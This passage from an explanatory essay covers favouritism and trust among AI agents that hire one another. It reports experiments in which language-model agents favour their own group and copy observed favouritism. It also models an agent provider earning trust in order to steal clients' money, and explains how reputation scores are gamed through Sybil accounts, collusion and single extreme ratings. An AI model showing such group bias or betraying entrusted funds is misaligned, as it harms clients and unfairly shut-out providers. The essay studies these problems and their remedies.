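To find out what in the log caused the favouritism, Chen replaced it with scripted histories. In one, each group favours its own members. In another, everyone splits evenly. In a third, the agent's own group favours the other group. In a fourth, each group favours its own, but the insider in the decision has always been stingy to the agent and the outsider has always been generous. The table shows favouritism in the costly version, with labels hidden when the agent decides.

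| Model | Groups favour their own | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

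All 18 models favoured the outsider when their own group had done so, which a fixed preference for insiders can't explain. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have seen in their group. Some of this behaviour may instead be repayment, because an insider in a group that favours its own has usually been generous to the agent too. But repayment can't explain all of it, because most models still favoured insiders when the log contained only the model's own past gifts, and most favoured strangers who shared their group label.

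The last column shows whether an individual's track record displaced group membership. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, and the four smallest sided with the stingy insider. But when the labels were visible, mid-sized models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o moved back towards the insider. A client choosing between agents usually sees the provider's name, so fewer than eleven of these models may side with the outsider in realistic conditions.

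Other tests also suggest that the stronger models keep track of individuals. Agents running on 11 models gave an established member of a group about nine points and a newcomer about one, so a label without a track record was worth much less than a label with one. When a member of the agent's own group was caught cheating, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave that member nothing but treated the rest of the group almost as before. If a provider's agent fails badly and its other agents run on the same faulty software, a client would be wrong to keep trusting those other agents as before.

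GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism in ordinary play. Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it favoured insiders by 5.6 points after a scripted history in which each group favoured its own members. The effect was 5.0 points when the history contained only other agents' behaviour, and 0.2 when it contained only Astra's own. In ordinary play, every agent ran on Astra and began with an even split, so none saw any favouritism to copy. Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly any favouritism towards insiders. Testing a model only with copies of itself could miss how it behaves among less even-handed agents.

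Chen tried four wordings of the prompt and found that the size of these effects depends on the wording, especially for weaker models. A plain-prose wording removed GPT-4.1 mini's history effect (from 3.77 to −0.10) and most of GPT-4o's (from 2.45 to 0.58). Only the nine stronger OpenAI models kept a history effect above 2 points under every wording, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for those models. The label effect in the costly version remained small under all four wordings.

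Generosity with points is also much easier to observe than competence. The log records exactly what each agent gave, but a client that hires a payment agent may have to work out whether the job went well.

### Finding the reliable peer

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use peers' track records when they have to judge the past work themselves. The model receives several old questions with each peer's answers, but not the correct answers. It then receives a new question and the peers' answers to it. The peers have ordinary first names and no group labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether a track record outweighs a label.

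In the first test, one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, by rewarding correct final answers. They then swapped the peers' behaviour on the new question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when the peers explained their reasoning, accuracy changed by only −5.4 to +2.7 percentage points, because the models had mostly learned to judge the explanations. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in three of four cases when the peers gave only their final answers, so the record had some influence when the models had no explanations to judge.

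Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first reads only the history and writes notes on how reliable each peer has been. It then gets the new question, the peers' answers and its notes, but not the history. This prevents a persuasive new answer from affecting how it judges each peer's record.

Five models were each given four peers, one reliable and three deliberately wrong. On the GPQA science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer 85% to 92.5% of the time. Two small Qwen 3 models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On the easier MMLU-Pro questions, all five models scored above 80%. A model that can't tell which past answers were correct may trust whichever peers agree with it. An earlier benchmark, *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), measured a peer's "trust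 level" by how often the peer had agreed with the model, whether or not they were right.

The separate step also made models use the record. When the reliable peer suddenly gave a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, which suggests that it still checked the answer itself. Gemini's drop shows the danger of relying too heavily on a record, since an agent can change after earning a good one.

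These records were unusually easy to read, because one peer had answered every question correctly and the others had answered none correctly. If two payment agents instead had true success rates of 0.95 and 0.90, a client would need about 430 jobs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The test sets were also small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA.

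In an earlier experiment, Yujiao Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), four agents combine their answers to four puzzles into a password. An agent can pay a coin to check another's puzzle. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, and if nobody submits a password, an agent dies at random. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script. When the scripted agent was always right, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than the same models did without memory of earlier games. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checks from 1.9 to 1.2 per game, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. These figures include checks on every teammate, so they don't isolate trust in the scripted one.

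The Beta formula counts failures but ignores their order, which affected some of these models. When the scripted agent failed in the first two games, 57% of Sonnet 4.6's checks in the remaining games were on that agent. When the agent failed in the first and fifth games, the share was 24%, although the second failure was more recent. Consecutive failures can indicate a lasting fault, but the agent that failed in the first two games was right in all nine games that followed.

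A harness can also keep the records and choose the peers itself. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), six agents answered questions together, but only two had useful evidence. An algorithm chose whose answer each agent would read, and it learned from the results. When it kept its records from 40 earlier questions, agents consulted another agent with useful evidence more often, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B. Final-answer scores changed by −1.3 and +0.2 points respectively, neither distinguishable from zero. The algorithm had access to scores based on the correct answers, which most clients don't have.

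### What one review did on Airbnb

Field experiments with people show more directly what happens when a record appears next to a group cue. In *Reducing Discrimination in the Sharing Economy with Reviews*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2019) sent Airbnb hosts requests from fictitious guests who differed only in name and reviews. The journal article *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* describes their four experiments, which involved 1,801 hosts between 2016 and 2018.

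Without a review, hosts accepted 47.9% of guests with white-sounding names and 28.8% of guests with African-American-sounding names. With one positive review from another host, they accepted 56.2% and 58.1%, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. A blank review or one that was not positive also reduced the gap. But when guests described themselves as tidy and friendly, a gap of 12.8 percentage points remained, about the same as without the claim. An agent card that promises fast and accurate transfers is more like a guest's self-description than a review.

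One review had a surprisingly large effect, given that one clean job in the Beta example narrows the gap between the two providers only from 15 points to about 12. Hosts may have been unsure of their beliefs about the groups, so a little evidence changed them. A review also shows that another host accepted the guest, which Cui and colleagues suggest may encourage others to do the same. That would help explain why a blank review worked. If AI clients respond in the same way, an agent's first review could help it much more than the evidence in the review would alone, which would make a fake one attractive.

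Longer records can reverse discrimination. *The Dynamics of Discrimination* (Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg, 2019) reports a field experiment in which the researchers posted questions on a mathematics forum from accounts with male or female usernames. Among accounts with no record, questions under female names earned less reputation than those under male names. The researchers then built up other accounts to the top quarter of the forum by reputation and randomly assigned usernames to them. Among these accounts, questions under female names earned more reputation than those under male names.

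The researchers argue that this pattern helps identify the cause. If users disliked rewarding women, the penalty should persist when a woman and a man have the same record. If everyone held correct beliefs about the groups, the penalty should shrink but never reverse. A reversal makes sense if some users underrate women and others know it, because the others can infer that a woman had to post better questions to earn the same reputation. The researchers found no significant discrimination in how users rated answers, which are easier to judge objectively, even when the answers came from new accounts.

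An auditor could run a similar test on an AI client by putting the same record under both providers' names and lengthening it from no jobs to 100. If the client prefers the known name only because of its beliefs about success rates, the preference should fade roughly as in the Beta table. If the preference is just as strong after 100 clean jobs, taste is a more likely explanation. The auditor would also have to vary the record's content, because a client that ignores records would show no change either.

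A track record helps only those who can get one. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* reports that guests with reviews are more likely to book successfully, but that guests perceived as Black or Latino/Hispanic have been less likely to have reviews. Airbnb made it easier for people who travel on someone else's booking to get their own reviews. An agent marketplace could similarly credit a subagent for its part of a job, so that an unknown provider's agent could build a record before any client hires it directly.

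## What happens when many agents rely on the same proxies?

An unknown provider can still sell to others if one client avoids it, but if nearly all clients avoid it for the same reason, it may have less reason to improve its agents, or no chance to produce the evidence that would change clients' minds. Economists and physicists have shown how this could happen in mathematical models and simulations. Nobody has yet observed it in a market where AI agents hire one another, so the supporting observations come from experiments with people and separate tests of language models.

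### How a belief can make itself true

Kenneth Arrow noted in 1973 that an employer's low opinion of a group can be self-fulfilling, because it discourages the group's workers from investing in their skills. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) develops this idea into a model of two groups that start out identical and take the same test. The groups could also be agents from two countries.

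Suppose a client gains 10 euros from a good agent and loses 40 from a bad one, so it has to be 80% sure that an agent is good. It has a test that every good agent passes, but so do half the bad ones. If a share g of the group's agents is good, the probability that a passing agent is good is

g / (g + (1 − g)/2).

This reaches 80% when g is two thirds. Suppose also that developers' costs of making an agent good are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 euros, and that a developer earns 1,600 euros if clients accept its agent.

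If clients accept agents that pass, a good agent always earns the 1,600 euros and a bad one earns it half the time. Making an agent good is then worth 800 euros, so the 80% of developers whose costs are below 800 euros do it. A passing agent has an 89% chance of being good, so clients are right to accept it. If clients refuse even the agents that pass, developers gain nothing by making their agents good, so none do. Every agent in the group is then bad, and clients are right to refuse them all.

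Clients can hold the first belief about one country's agents and the second about another's, even though developers in both countries face the same costs. An auditor who compared the clients' expectations with actual success rates would find both beliefs accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that developers in the second country are less capable.

Both sides lose from the second belief. Clients earn an average of 4 euros per candidate from the trusted group and nothing from the other. But as Coate and Loury point out, no single employer can break the pattern, because workers don't know which employer they will meet and won't invest just to satisfy one. A large marketplace might have enough influence to break it. The pattern is also weaker if developers can sell the same agent to people or in other markets, since they then have a reason to make it good whatever these clients believe.

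### Remedies for a self-fulfilling belief

The table applies several remedies to the example, starting from the point where clients refuse the whole group.

| Remedy | Share of the group's agents that become good |
|---|---|
| Hide the group label from clients | 80%, if the group is at most a sixth of all candidates |
| Pay 700 euros to each developer that makes its agent good | 70% at first, and 80% after the payments end |
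| Pay developers a bonus when a client accepts their agent | 0%, because clients accept none |
| Pay clients to accept the group's agents | 0% |
| Require clients to accept both groups at the same rate | 20%, if the group is under a tenth of all candidates |

Hiding the label works because the larger group has enough good agents to keep their overall share above two thirds. Clients then accept any agent that passes, which gives developers in the distrusted group a reason to invest. Coate and Loury considered a similar rule for employers but thought it unenforceable, because a regulator can't see everything an employer takes into account. The operator of an AI client has more control over what the client sees, although writing style or a web address might still reveal an agent's group.

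Paying developers to invest works only if someone can verify that they did. Paying clients to accept agents fails because it gives developers no reason to invest. A client that expects every agent in the group to be bad will refuse them all if the payment is below 40 euros and accept them all if it is higher. Either way, developers gain nothing by investing.

The quota leads to the outcome Coate and Loury warn about. Clients accept 90% of the trusted group's agents and now have to accept the same share of the other, smaller group. They do this by accepting failing agents from the smaller group, at a loss of 40 euros each. Equalizing the rates by refusing passing agents from the trusted group would cost more, because each is worth 4.44 euros on average and that group has more than nine times as many candidates. In the end, clients accept every good agent from the smaller group and 87.5% of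 the bad ones. Making an agent good is then worth only 200 euros, so 20% of that group's developers do it. If the quota ends, clients go back to refusing the group.

In this example, the quota still leaves more good agents than before. In other cases, Coate and Loury find that a quota can lower the share of skilled workers in the group it was meant to help. They also describe conditions under which a quota permanently eliminates the negative stereotype, for instance when the test is a weak indicator of whether someone invested. They generally prefer rewarding workers for getting good jobs to paying employers to promote them, except where employers accept nobody from the group, as here, because a reward that nobody can earn has no effect. A quota may then be the only workable option if nobody can verify investment or hide the label.

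### When nobody tries the unknown group

A group of good agents can also remain distrusted because nobody finds out that they are good. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and learns only about the ones played. In each round, a new firm hires one worker from a pool, and all later firms can see how skilled that worker is. The two groups of workers are identical, but the firms don't know this and estimate separately for each group how well characteristics such as exam scores predict skill. Each firm hires whoever looks best, since hiring someone else to learn more would benefit only later firms.

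A few unlucky early hires can make one group look worse than it is. If one candidate from each group applies in every round, the error tends to correct itself, because the favoured group's candidate is sometimes so weak that a firm hires from the other group and learns more about it. But if the favoured group sends many candidates, one of them nearly always looks good enough to hire. For a simple version of the model with N rounds, Komiyama and Noda prove that slightly more than log₂ N majority candidates per minority candidate is enough to create a substantial risk that no firm ever hires from the minority again. With 1,000 rounds, that is about ten to one.

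Their first remedy is a subsidy that is larger when the estimate for a candidate is more uncertain. If the estimate is 80 but the data are also consistent with 95, the subsidy covers the difference of 15, so firms choose as if the optimistic figure were true. The subsidy shrinks as evidence accumulates. A cheaper version stops once there is enough data for firms to keep learning through ordinary hiring.

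The second remedy requires every firm to interview at least one candidate from each group. It works if interviews reveal a lot, but it takes interview places away from stronger majority candidates. In Komiyama and Noda's simulations, dropping the requirement after the first 100 of 1,000 rounds led to better hires than keeping it. Similarly, a company could give one unknown payment agent a small test with each batch of work until it has enough results to judge the group.

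Subsidised trials solve only the second problem. If the group's developers never invested, trials will confirm that their agents are bad. A marketplace should therefore test some of the group's agents itself before choosing a remedy. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which people played firms and workers. The researchers induced statistical discrimination, then practically eliminated it by paying firms to hire the disfavoured workers. Komiyama and Noda add that the effect was short-lived when a subsidy ended before people's beliefs had changed.

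### Small leads where failures are rare

The type of work also affects how long an early disadvantage lasts. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) compares jobs in which employers mainly notice successes with jobs in which they mainly notice failures. Payment agents do the second kind of work, because a correct transfer attracts little notice but a wrong one can cause serious harm.

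Suppose a client thinks the known provider's agent has a 90% chance of being reliable and the unknown provider's agent has an 89% chance. In the simplest version of the model, a reliable agent never fails and an unreliable one eventually does. The client starts with the known agent and becomes more confident in it after each transfer without a failure. The unknown agent gets work only if the known one fails, which happens at most one time in ten, so a difference of one percentage point in the client's initial estimates decides who gets nearly all the work.

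If the job is to find security flaws, the client may instead be waiting for a rare success. Each day without one lowers its opinion of the known agent, and soon it rates that agent no higher than the unknown one. The client then treats the two equally, so a small early lead has only a small effect.

Bardhi and colleagues find that this contrast persists when wages can adjust, and that the disadvantage grows when jobs are scarcer. An unknown provider therefore might not overcome the disadvantage by charging less. Their result is theoretical, but it suggests that marketplaces should reserve trial jobs for newcomers mainly in work where failures are rare and serious.

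### An irrelevant label that organises trust

When agents learn from each other, a meaningless label can come to divide the whole population. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 simple learning agents that discuss yes-or-no questions. Each agent has its own opinions and its own level of trust in each of the others. In each step, one agent states an opinion and another reacts.

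The listener compares its agreement with the message, h, with its distrust of the speaker, d. It considers the message plausible to the degree

Z = Φ(h) + Φ(d) − 2Φ(h)Φ(d),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Z is low when the listener disagrees with someone it trusts or agrees with someone it distrusts. The listener then changes its opinion and its trust in the direction that raises Z, with the larger change in whichever it is less sure of. It moves towards the opinions of those it trusts and away from the opinions of those it distrusts. Agreement builds trust and disagreement reduces it.

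Every agent also has a label, A or B, which is unrelated to the questions. A biased listener adds b to its agreement with a speaker who shares its label and subtracts b if the speaker has the other label. If b is 0.5, a mild agreement of h = 0.3 counts as 0.8 when the labels match and −0.2 when they differ, so a speaker with the other label loses trust even though it agreed.

| Bias | Result |
|---|---|
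| Almost none, or very few biased agents | Two hostile camps that have nothing to do with the labels |
| Towards the agent's own label, in most agents | Trust and opinions both follow the labels |
| Stronger, but with many unbiased agents | Trust follows the labels, but opinions don't |
| Towards the other label, in enough agents | Agents distrust their own group, and no stable camps form |

The third result persisted when Caticha and colleagues ran twelve such populations for 2,000 times as many interactions, so it was not just a slow version of the second. The average alignment between opinions and labels barely moved, from 0.033 to 0.034 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The outcome depends on how many agents are biased as well as how strongly, so auditing one agent isn't enough to predict what the population will do.

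The researchers also tested whether a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, updates its opinions and trust in the same way. In one experiment, the model read invented historical records and the conclusion of an analyst with a stated track record. The researchers then measured how much contrary evidence it took to reverse the model's answer. The model's opinion changed in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 cases. In a second experiment, the model rated another agent's reliability before and after a new message, and its rating changed in the predicted direction in 86.0% of 712 cases.

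Neither experiment included group labels, so they support the update rule for one model but not the discriminatory states, which have so far appeared only in the simulation. The researchers also added the bias by hand, and real models may have much less of it, as GPT-6 Astra and the newest Claude models did in ordinary play in Chen's points game. But visible labels can divide groups of real language models, as the factions in the voting games run by Del Giudice and colleagues show.

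### One shared error

When many clients run on the same model, they share its mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. Suppose ten clients consider a new provider with good agents, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the clients make errors independently, the chance that all ten reject it is one in ten billion. If they all run on one model and see the same agent card, the chance is 10%. Both cases average one wrong rejection, but in the second a single error shuts the provider out of the market.

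Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a group's decisions can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. Suppose three clients decide by majority vote. If they all use the same model, which is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If they use three independent models that are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. Clients seldom vote on providers, but they do something similar when they share ratings.

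Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which harm is more serious. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, warns that some people may get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes such exclusion more likely, and presents the loss of information as a better objection. The two harms are connected in the example with ten clients, because no client tried the provider, and even one that did could have shown the others that they were wrong.

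Agents that share a base model don't always make the same decisions. Bommasani found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but the effect of sharing a model depended on how developers had adapted it. In shopping tests by Song and colleagues, models from different developers mostly preferred the same websites, so using different models doesn't guarantee independent decisions. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices in coordination games were much more alike than people's when nothing rewarded agreement.

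Markets can reduce such crowding. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose the carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings reacted to their choices. On the first day, orders were extremely concentrated, but whether they stayed that way depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part. This correction may be weaker among software agents, because a popular payment agent can run thousands of copies at once, whereas a popular truck fills up and some customers have to try another.

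### Who bears the loss

New developers probably lose the most, since they have neither a familiar name nor a record. A developer that offers a good agent at a fair price might never learn why nobody hired it. Developers that expect to be passed over may not enter the market, and counts of the losses will leave them out.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so agents from different hosting companies carry the same model name whether or not the host maintains its software carefully. If clients judge agents by model name, careless hosts damage the reputation of careful ones, and a careful host gets only part of the reward for its work. This weakens its reason to be careful, much as the refusals in Coate and Loury's model discourage investment.

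Users lose out when their clients choose a worse or more expensive agent, and when fewer providers remain to compete for their business. They may not notice, because the client reports what it bought and not what it passed over. Some users may gain, since a shared favourite is often a reasonable choice and picking it saves searching. Shared evaluations can also help those being evaluated. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Peng and Garg, who found that monoculture can help applicants identify viable matches, although it makes outcomes more variable for those already at high risk. Nobody has measured these gains and losses in a market of agents.

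The loss may also be greater for some of the people behind the agents than for others. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that correlated biases in language models cause hiring to exclude some groups more often than others. If clients share a bias against agents from a certain country, they may all refuse agents built by developers there.

### Can an agent hide its owner?

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Private Again* that a buying agent can also make discrimination against its owner impossible by shopping through its own account, paying with a single-use card and having the goods sent to a parcel locker. The shop would know nothing about the owner's race, neighbourhood or past purchases, so it could not use them to raise prices or steer the owner towards particular products.

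The same anonymity would make discrimination harder to prove. American law often requires a plaintiff to show that a seller treated similar people from another group better, or that a practice harmed one group more. If the shop's records contain only agents, the plaintiff cannot make these comparisons. Mukherjee and Chang also expect wealthy and technically skilled people to adopt these agents first, leaving those who still shop under their own names to bear more of the discrimination. Shops that profit from customer profiles might refuse to deal with agents.

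Their argument is legal and conceptual, and it depends on the shop being unable to tell the agent from any other customer. They acknowledge that a device's settings, payment details, a delivery address or links between visits could reveal the owner. The agent's own label could too, since an agent card names a provider and a shop may be able to see which model or subscription tier the agent uses.

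Suppose that 20% of a shop's customers are wealthy, and that 60% of the wealthy customers and 10% of the others use a premium agent. Then 60% of the customers with premium agents are wealthy, compared with 10% of those without. The shop can charge customers with premium agents more without knowing anyone's name. An agent's default language or the country of its registry could similarly suggest where its owner comes from. If an agent is popular mainly within one ethnic group, a shop that gives it worse offers discriminates against that group, perhaps without knowing it.

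Anonymity also offers less protection where the law requires identification, as it does for many banking services. For instance, the company's payment agent could not hide the company's identity from a bank that must identify its customers.

An agent's label reveals least about its owner when people of every kind use the same agent. Mukherjee and Chang suggest public or subsidised agents for people who can't afford one, which would move the market in that direction. But if everyone buys through one agent, its errors affect them all.

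Outsiders could still run a relabelling test on a shop, but they would also need to know who uses each agent to show which people are worse off because of any difference. Mukherjee and Chang propose that agent providers keep records that only a court can open. Summaries of such records might show who uses each agent without naming any buyer to the shop.

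## Can reputation scores replace coarse proxies?

A client choosing among unfamiliar agents has no record of its own dealings with them. A reputation system collects reports on agents' past conduct and shows a summary, such as an average rating, to clients who haven't used them. If 200 other companies have already used one of the three payment agents, the company can learn from their experience without paying for a trial transfer.

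A score can also deter misconduct, because a provider that cheats one client may lose everybody's future business rather than only that client's. This depends on victims reporting what happened and on the provider not being able to get rid of the score easily.

### From ratings to a score

The simplest score is the mean of all ratings, which is easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and the system sets no limits on a rating, anyone can bring the mean to a target τ with one rating of

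(n + 1)τ − nm.

Adding a single rating of 290 to 20 ratings that average 80 raises the mean to 90. If ratings stop at 100, the same increase takes 20 ratings of 100. A median is harder to manipulate, because an attacker needs to control about half the ratings to set it at will.

A mean also gives every rating the same weight. EigenTrust, an algorithm for peer-to-peer networks, gives more weight to raters who have high scores themselves. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, describes how it works. Each participant divides one unit of trust among the others according to its experience with them. An agent's score then depends on how much trust it receives and from whom:

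score of j = sum over all i of (score of i × share of i's trust that goes to j).

The algorithm looks for scores that this calculation leaves unchanged. Suppose agent A gives three quarters of its trust to B and the rest to C, B divides its trust equally between A and C, and C gives all of its trust to A. The scores are then 42% for A, 32% for B and 26% for C. B's score is three quarters of A's because B receives trust only from A.

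B and C can collude by giving all their trust to each other, which leaves A with nothing. To limit this, EigenTrust can reserve part of the total for participants that the designer trusts from the start. The table shows what happens if the designer reserves 20% for A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reserved, honest ratings | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| Nothing reserved, B and C collude | 0% | 50% | 50% |
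| 20% reserved for A, honest ratings | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 20% reserved for A, B and C collude | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Even with the reserved share, collusion raises B's score from 29% to 42%, because trust that reaches B or C keeps circulating between them. Their scores would fall to zero only if A stopped trusting both.

### Starting again under a new name

A provider with a bad score can drop its identity and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how this affects a community of strangers. Players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, some players leave and the same number of new ones join.

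When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. A cheater then earns 2 instead of 1 in the round they cheat, but loses 1 in the next round instead of earning 1. Cheating is therefore unprofitable as long as at least half of the players stay on each round. When players can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new name and cheat again, earning 2 every time because the others cooperate with newcomers.

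The community can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues". Suppose that 10% of players are new in each round. Established players cheat every newcomer they meet, newcomers accept this for one round, and all other pairs cooperate. An established player who cheats another established player still gains 1. In the next round it would have earned 1.1 on average under its old name, but under a new name it can expect to lose 0.8. With a 90% chance that it is still playing, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, which is more than it gained by cheating. But honest newcomers suffer too, and the average payoff across all players falls from 1 to 0.91.

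In theory, a rule more lenient toward newcomers can also sustain cooperation. Everyone trusts newcomers until somebody cheats, and then nobody ever cooperates again. But a single malicious player or accidental mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable convention achieves much more cooperation than requiring dues from newcomers. Some distrust of new agents therefore follows from how easily agents can change names, and need not be a sign of prejudice.

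An entry fee would let others trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out those who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per market. The issuer would have to make sure nobody gets two in the same market, but the pseudonym wouldn't reveal who the person is.

### Many names at once

Someone who can easily create new names can also use several at once. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities, for example to praise its own agent. Reid and colleagues note that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Running many agents is not in itself an attack, but a system that counted each agent as an independent voice would greatly overestimate how many independent voices there were.

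John Douceur published the classic analysis of the attack in 2002. According to Prost's summary, he showed that a network can't prevent it without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, except trivial ones that give everyone the same score. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of who trusts whom, so renaming the participants doesn't change their scores. The proof assumes that an attacker can create unlimited identities and make up the trust between them. Such an attacker can copy the whole network using false identities. The copy of the most trusted participant then has the same pattern of trust around it as the original, so a symmetric function must give it the same score.

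Some asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof. They measure trust from a particular starting point, such as the client's own past partners, and a copied network has no link to that point. But a starting point isn't always enough, as Prost lists EigenTrust with reserved trust, which is asymmetric, as not Sybil-proof. In the example above, C could be a false identity that B created to keep trust circulating.

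### Ratings that are too harsh or too kind

A rival can also attack an agent by rating it unfairly. Some systems discourage this by penalizing all criticism. On the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, for example, a user who votes down an answer loses one point of reputation. The penalty deters honest votes as well as malicious ones.

Ratings are more often too high. According to Prost, early research on eBay found that feedback was overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal. Buyers and sellers rated each other, so a complaint could provoke one in return. One buyer told Friedman and Resnick that, after a mix-up, the seller sent a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. Friedman and Resnick also cite two studies in which negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some products, while positive comments had no clear effect.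 If almost every agent has a score between 98 and 100, a client can learn more from a few complaints than from the average score.

### Earning trust in order to steal

A reputation score can mislead even when every rating is genuine, because a provider may behave well until there is enough money to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice between staying honest and stealing. A better reputation brings a provider more business, which makes honesty more valuable but also gives the provider access to more of other people's money.

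Let v be the money an agent handles in a month, θ the share it could steal, f its fee and r the cost of starting again. The provider may also have to post a deposit, equal to a share s of v, which it forfeits if it steals. Leaving aside the cost of good service and of locking up the deposit, stealing brings in more than honest work that month if

(θ − f − s)v > r.

Suppose a payment agent handles 40,000 euros a month for a 1% fee, and its provider could steal all of it and start again under a new identity for 1,000 euros. If the provider has posted no deposit, theft brings in 38,600 euros more than an honest month, after the cost of starting again. Even if the new identity then earned nothing for a year, the provider would lose only 4,800 euros in fees. A better reputation might bring in ten times as much business, but it would not remove the temptation, because the amount the provider could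 steal would grow tenfold along with the fees.

A deposit of 90% can make honesty more profitable than theft. If locking up the money costs 90 euros a month, an honest month is worth 310 euros, and theft brings in only 2,690 euros more than that. A year without income would cost the provider 3,720 euros, which is more than it would gain by stealing. But if it could regain its old volume in eight months, it would lose only 2,480 euros, and theft would again be more profitable. Gatta and colleagues also point out that deposits make honest work less profitable, so an operator can't simply keep raising them. A deposit also deters theft only if somebody can detect the theft and confiscate the deposit.

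### Ratings in a public registry

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* provides the most detailed evidence on how a reputation system for AI agents works in practice. It examines ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent identity and reputation, which lets anyone register or rate an agent. The researchers collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 until 13 May, and found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

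*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* identifies suspected false reviewers by tracing who first put money into each reviewer's account. If the money for several reviewers traces back to the same account, the researchers flag them as a possible Sybil group. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around the rule by funding a new account and rating from it.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
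|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on a score | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The fourth row covers only agents that also had ratings from other reviewers. Flagged ratings inflated scores on Ethereum but lowered them on the other two blockchains. The largest groups rated many agents in turn, giving similar scores with the same tags, which suggests automated bulk rating. The size of the effect is uncertain because reviewers use different scales. Under the tag "review", for example, some rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100.

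The method may flag some honest reviewers. A cryptocurrency exchange or an agent platform may be the first to fund the accounts of many unrelated customers, so a shared funder doesn't prove a shared owner. But other evidence suggests that few ratings come from real clients. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment these agents usually accept.

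Scores are also very easy to manipulate. Among agents with ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, a single perfect rating could lift the median agent's score to 90. Because the registry hardly limits the size of a rating, one false rating can ruin a good score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

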